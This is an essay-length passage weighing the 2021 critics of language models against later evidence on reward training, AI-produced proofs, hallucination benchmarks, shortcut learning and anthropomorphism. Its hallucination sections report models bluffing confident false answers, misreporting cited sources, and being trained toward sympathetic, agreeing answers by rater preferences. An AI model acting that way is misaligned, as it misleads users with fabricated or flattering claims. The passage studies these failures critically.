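Rewards might give a model an ability it lacked, or might make it use an existing ability more often. To find out which, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is

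1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The reward-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt. After training, it has a 50% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its score on one attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve over 99% of the problems and the trained model only 60%.

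Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, since random guessing would solve a given AIME problem at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved. At least one attempt reached the right answer by valid reasoning on 24 of 25 school-level problems and on five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly, so guessing explains little of the result.

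Zhang and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a small share of tokens. They ran the Qwen3-4B base model and its reward-trained version side by side on the AIME problems. The base model wrote everything except at the 4% or so of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and there the researchers used the trained model's token. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself.

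"Alright" contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have had some ability that it wasn't using. But the trained model helped more than the 4% figure suggests, because it had to process the whole solution to make each choice, and each choice affects everything the base model writes afterwards. With these substitutions, the average solution grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's own.

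Other researchers think rewards can create new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that when a model gets better at simple steps it already knows, it can learn to combine them into solutions it could not reach before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reward training can take a model beyond the abilities of its base version.

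Both sides may be describing the same process. As janus argued about larger models, a small gain in accuracy at each step can make a nearly hopeless long task feasible. If rewarding a model on easier problems brings such a gain, a researcher who allows 256 attempts at a hard problem may see what looks like a new ability, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

More important for the critics' argument, a model can't learn from rewards unless some of its attempts are correct. If all of them are wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. The first correct solutions therefore have to come from the base model, which was trained only on text. That doesn't make the base model good at mathematics, because someone with 128 of its attempts and no answer key can't tell which to believe. But the claim that text contains too little information to learn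 a task is about what a learner could extract from text, so even a rare success by valid reasoning counts against it.

### Sums without a calculator

In 2026 Bender suggested that chatbot products may route arithmetic to a calculator, which would be another reason to distrust impressive results. Many of these products can run code, so a correct sum is weak evidence of the language model's own ability unless the test rules out tools.

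Models have passed such tests since at least 2020, when GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without a calculator. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the cut-off for a gold medal. OpenAI said its model had used neither tools nor the internet. A calculator would have been little help anyway, because contestants have to write proofs. The scores are evidence against Bender's suggestion about calculators, but they don't show what a model can learn from text alone, because both models had received extensive post-training.

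### Two open problems

A critic can still argue that Olympiad problems resemble thousands of published ones, so a model might solve them by recombining familiar solutions. Unsolved problems are a stricter test because they have no existing solution to copy.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given n points on a flat surface. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, by spacing the grid more cleverly. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number. The model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician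 Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Nobody could have found this by drawing points, because n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹.

Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at the right distance. Number theorists knew these systems well but had not expected them to matter here. OpenAI's announcement describes the model as general-purpose and not specifically trained for mathematics. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the paper has no human co-authors.

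Mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought it showed that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck was more cautious. He told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Some of the experts OpenAI consulted noted that proving the conjecture would probably have required deeper new insights than finding a counterexample did.

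In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that transforms vectors, and a subspace is invariant if the rule never moves a vector out of it. For example, the line through a globe's poles is invariant when the globe spins. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a setting central to physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

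*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that on 5 November, nine days before completing the proof, Claude read a construction that OpenAI had produced for an easier problem. That construction built an operator from blocks and kept them apart with projections that commute with the operator, meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result. The operator can never move a vector out of the subspace that such a projection maps onto, and Claude needed to avoid creating a subspace like that. Claude therefore kept the idea of building from blocks but linked copies of a block through small disturbances.

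In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the computer-checked version and ran it through three separate proof checkers. It also confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces for which people found counterexamples in the 1980s.

Neither model could have succeeded by repeating what most of its sources said, because the prevailing opinion was that Erdős was right, and two preprints from 2023 claimed that the invariant subspaces always exist. If both results are still recombination, then recombination can include choosing a distant tool, adapting it and keeping a long argument consistent. That is very different from the "haphazardly" assembled text that Bender and colleagues described in 2021. The results don't show that the models understand mathematics as people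 do. Nor do they show that text alone made the proofs possible, since both models also had post-training.

### Why mathematics may need less grounding

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each Aᵢ must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A clerk could check such a sequence by comparing the shapes of the symbols without understanding them, as Searle imagined himself doing in the Chinese room.

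Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. If a proof has 100 lines, with 50 permissible choices for each, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible sequences, so a model needs some sense of which steps are promising. But that sense can also come from text and practice, because mathematical objects are largely defined by how they relate to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly think that structure can fully determine the meaning of words such as "and" and "or".

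The same idea explains why the ambiguity in the cutlery example is less serious in mathematics. A similar ambiguity exists between i and −i, since swapping them throughout the arithmetic of complex numbers leaves every true equation true. But mathematicians aren't missing a fact about which one is "really" i, because the relations are all there is to know. There is more to know about forks than their relations, and a diner will notice if the model gets that wrong.

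Mathematics also suits training on rewards because a program can mark large numbers of answers quickly, whereas it can't tell whether advice about a jammed door would have worked. Models therefore get the most correction in a subject that may need the least grounding, so their success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well they will do at physical tasks such as repairing a boat.

### Did the additions supply what was missing?

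Labelled data, unit tests and images made models far more reliable, but arithmetic and competition problems were already possible without them. GPT-3 had done sums that the octopus paper put beyond any model trained on text alone, and base models can sometimes solve competition problems by valid reasoning. On one reading, this history still vindicates the critics, because Bender and Koller named all three additions as kinds of training data their argument didn't cover, and developers went on to use them. DeepSeek-V3's improvement on AIME shows how much some of these additions can matter.

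The other reading is that the additions are too limited to supply meaning. An answer key for mathematics problems contains no information about coconuts, and a rater's ranking contains very little. This may well be true, but if models improved this much without what critics say is missing, then it wasn't necessary for the tasks they now perform. A critic can't claim both that the additions explain success on a task by supplying meaning and that models still have no meaning on that task. The critic could divide the tasks and say, for instance, that running code supplies the meaning of programs while nothing yet supplies the meaning of "coconut". That position is coherent and predicts that models will remain weakest where the additions supply the least meaning.

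Bender concedes that, by the 2020 definition, a model trained on captioned pictures may have a little meaning, while one trained on text and an answer key for mathematics has no link between words and physical things. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025 that never learned from images, averaged 79.8% on the 2024 AIME problems. DeepSeek reported 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which can also read pictures, so training on images made no visible difference to these scores. The two models might score differently on a test about knots or furniture, but the definition alone can't predict by how much.

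## Which of the critics' warnings held up?

Bender and colleagues warned that language models would produce fluent falsehoods, that their test scores came from superficial clues, that readers would see intent where there was none, and that research on them might be a dead end. These warnings can come true for reasons unrelated to grounding. Doctors once blamed malaria on bad air around swamps, and people who avoided swamps did catch less of it, but only because mosquitoes breed there. A correct warning supports the critics' theory only if missing grounding explains the result better than other causes.

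### Fluent falsehoods

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. A translation program had turned it into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues cited the case to show what can happen when readers trust a fluent translation of a text they can't read, and they expected longer, more coherent output to make errors even harder to notice.

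How often current models state falsehoods depends heavily on the questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPT-5 models hallucinated about 1% of the time on one test of long answers about well-documented topics. The paper's own test, which is much harder, starts with 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model then asks follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. Outside programming, a claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, and the same model without web search did so about 60% of the time. These figures are approximate because an automatic judge marked the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a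 source supported a claim.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. The last column shows false answers as a share of all responses, calculated by multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of responses that were not fully correct.

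| Model, late 2025 | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers to all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, but also more than twice as many false ones. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, and the highest share of correct answers is 68%, for Claude Fable 5.1. A model can achieve a low hallucination rate partly by declining to answer often, but users should want it to decline when it doesn't have the answer.

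The evidence from everyday use is mixed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites an October 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, which found significant issues in 45% of AI assistants' responses. That figure includes problems with sourcing, which affected 31% of responses, so it is not a rate of false statements. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the responses to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated facts as current, or applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

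The critics were clearly right to warn about falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed rival explanation for them in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and it doesn't involve grounding. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues relate such errors to the simpler task of telling valid statements from erroneous ones. A language model can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above a certain threshold. Half of the statements in this task come from the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and half are random errors. If the model misclassifies a share err_iiv of them, the share of errors in its own output is at least

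err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could make, and δ measures how inaccurate its probabilities are at the threshold. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess the birthdays of people whose dates are missing from its training text. This makes err_iiv about ½. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. A model with accurate probabilities will therefore be wrong nearly every time it states such a date.

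The proof also gives a way to estimate how many such gaps a model has. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained just to predict that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for this answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. With t = 0.9, an error loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should decline. Human ratings create a similar pressure,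 according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

This account fits the pattern of errors better than a lack of grounding does. A text-only model has no more contact with Albert Einstein than with Adam Kalai, but models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it. A person with perfect eyesight who had never come across Kalai's birthday wouldn't know it either, though they would probably admit it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well how likely their answers to multiple-choice questions are to be right, which counts against the possible objection that recognising one's own ignorance takes contact with the world. Web search, which gave Opus 4.5 mainly more text, also halved its error rate.

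The rival account also has weaknesses. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in blaming errors partly on how everyone grades models. They argue for their claim about grading but report no experiment in which a model trained under the new scoring hallucinated less. Rare facts also can't explain why models with web search cite a real paper and then misreport it. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model wrote that a set of test questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper it cited requires answers that don't change over time. Missing grounding doesn't explain this error either, because noticing it only requires comparing one text with another.

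Kalai and colleagues' account supports part of the critics' case, because it traces errors to training models to match the distribution of text rather than to tell the truth. But developers can change what they reward without connecting any word to the thing it refers to. Kalai and colleagues also reject the view, held by Floridi and colleagues, that hallucinations are inevitable. A program that answered from a fixed list of facts and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, although it would be just as ungrounded as a language model.

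### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Bender and colleagues cited a 2019 study by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao as part of their evidence that BERT did not understand language. BERT had scored 77% on a test that involved picking the assumption that makes an argument work, only three points below people with no training in the task. But it was relying on accidental clues such as the word "not". When Niven and Kao added a negated copy of each argument with the answer reversed, BERT's score fell to about the level of guessing.

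In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and others ran a similar check on newer models. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In another test, adding a single clause to a question cut accuracy by up to 65%.

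The evidence from the changed names and numbers is weaker than it first appeared. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. Allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a worked solution.

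This doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right could easily score 76 or 84 on another 100 similar questions, so a comparison with only 100 original questions can miss a small drop. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the questions with irrelevant clauses, which had produced the most striking failures.

Such changes affect newer models less. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 original questions in seven ways, each at increasing strength. Only GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting material. Changes to format and wording had little effect on the stronger models.

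Other researchers changed the names in a problem while keeping its logic. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), models had to work out the state of a game several steps ahead from its written rules. Renaming everything in the rules reduced performance only mildly. Random strings did the least harm and ordinary dictionary words the most, probably because the usual meanings of those words conflicted with their role in the game.

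*INDUCTION* (2026) reports a trial with 30 logic problems. After the researchers renamed the symbols, Gemini 3 solved 10 problems instead of 12, and GPT-5.2 solved 22 instead of 20. These changes go in opposite directions and are small enough to be chance.

The critics were right about BERT and partly right about the models of 2024, but their warning fits current models much less well. A lack of grounding does not explain shortcuts well, because any learner will use a clue that works. A network trained on labelled photographs may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, even though photographs provide the kind of link to the world that BERT lacked. The remedy in both cases is to remove the clue, by photographing cows on beaches or adding negated arguments.

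If a system can follow rules for meaningless strings without grounding, then a lack of grounding can't explain why earlier models failed when someone changed the names in a question. Critics may still fairly argue that success with disguised symbols is no evidence of understanding, since Searle follows such rules in his Chinese room thought experiment without understanding Chinese.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

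*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, which develops such models, provides the strongest recent support for the critics' distrust of high scores. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

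According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the exam's questions come in groups of four, each with one original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

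Some of this drop is to be expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent attempts in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3 had a similar bias. The exam uses questions that a majority of people can answer, so some people would fall short of perfect consistency too. Even so, someone who relies on a model to read labels all day needs to know how often it will make mistakes, which is easy to underestimate from a score based on single attempts.

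Questions about what is in a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, also found that models were consistently weak at tasks people do easily. According to the paper, a low score can't show whether more training data would fix the problem.

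These models fail most often when they are given an image, which is awkward for the critics' theory because Bender and Koller held that images could supply some of what text lacks. The models in the exam also write well about mugs but can have trouble counting them. This is awkward for Harnad's version of the theory, in which words get their meaning from the ability to recognise things, so a system that recognises things badly should also use language badly.

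A more likely cause is that the model loses detail when it converts a picture into vectors. If the vectors don't record which mugs are steaming, more reasoning won't recover that information. This would explain why extra reasoning helps so little, though the exam doesn't test it directly. The critics can still say the failures show that the models have little contact with the world, but they would then be explaining poor vision, whereas their original claim was about language.

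### Seeing a mind in the text

Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) gives an example of how much a listener adds to a speaker's words. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A companion says yes. The first person takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the companion objects that they never said so. The companion's answer was only about the weather, and the listener inferred the advice by guessing at the companion's intentions. The 2021 paper warned that readers would make similar guesses about generated text.

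Experiments support this. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then judged which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, they chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns users' statements into questions, 23% of the time.

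People can know that they are talking to a program and still think it has a mind. In a survey that Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming published in 2024, about two-thirds of 300 Americans thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience, and people who used it more gave it higher ratings. The two-thirds figure includes everyone who chose anything above the lowest point on a 100-point scale, so it makes the belief sound stronger than it was.

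The critics' warning that people would attribute minds to chatbots has held up well, but it is a claim about human psychology. People would do this whether or not chatbots had minds, so it is not evidence for the critics' theory. People have sometimes mistaken ELIZA for a human, which undermines the opposing argument that a chatbot must understand because talking to it feels like talking to someone. Calling that impression an illusion, as Bender and colleagues do, requires separate evidence that the model has no communicative intent.

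The critics' warning about these habits of reading is more serious now that companies train models on people's ratings. The 2021 paper mainly addressed how readers interpret text after a model has produced it, but raters' reactions now also influence what models go on to write. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with them, and training on such ratings rewards a model for sounding sympathetic and confident. The warning would still apply if the models understood every word.

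### The garden path

Bender and colleagues feared that work on language models was misleading their field. In a sample of papers from its main conferences since 2018, about 26% cited the paper that introduced BERT. They argued that getting language models to do well on tests took time away from developing methods that capture meaning, or technology that works with small, well-documented collections of text in more languages. They thought it "far from clear" that the effort was bringing general language understanding any closer.

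The critics' warning that training models to predict text might lead nowhere was wrong as a forecast about engineering. This line of research led to systems that translate, write software and settle open mathematical problems, and no rival approach has produced a program with a comparable range. Developers added human ratings, rewards and images along the way, which critics can call a change of course, but they added these to models that had first learned to predict text.

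Defenders of the warning can answer that the aim was never to do well on tests. The 2021 paper acknowledged that a model might cheat its way through them. It also cites the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, who argued that researchers who use language models take on assumptions they rarely state. One option she described is to give up on theoretical insight and treat the models as "just some convenient technology". On this view, a model can be a useful product without advancing science.

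On this defence, the warning is not a forecast, because no performance could refute it. If the aim was insight, studying the models has provided some. Researchers have found a representation of the game board inside a network trained only on lists of moves, and have measured how closely models' representations of colour words match the colours people see. In 2020, both sides could do little more than argue about what a learner can get from form. Bender and colleagues granted that questions about what BERT and GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure were interesting.

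The critics' complaint about benchmarks has held up better. Researchers at the companies that build the models now make a version of it. Kelly and colleagues argue that standard tests measure the best a model can do and hide how unreliable it is, while Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests reward bluffing. However, both groups want to improve how models are scored rather than build a different kind of learner.

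The harm to other research is the hardest part to judge, because nobody can observe what else the field would have built with the same money and people. In 2021, over 90% of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers in total, had little or no support from language technology. Concentrating on ever larger models may well have delayed help for some of those speakers. But that delay would come from the amount of text the models need, so a grounded system that needed as much data would serve those languages just as badly.
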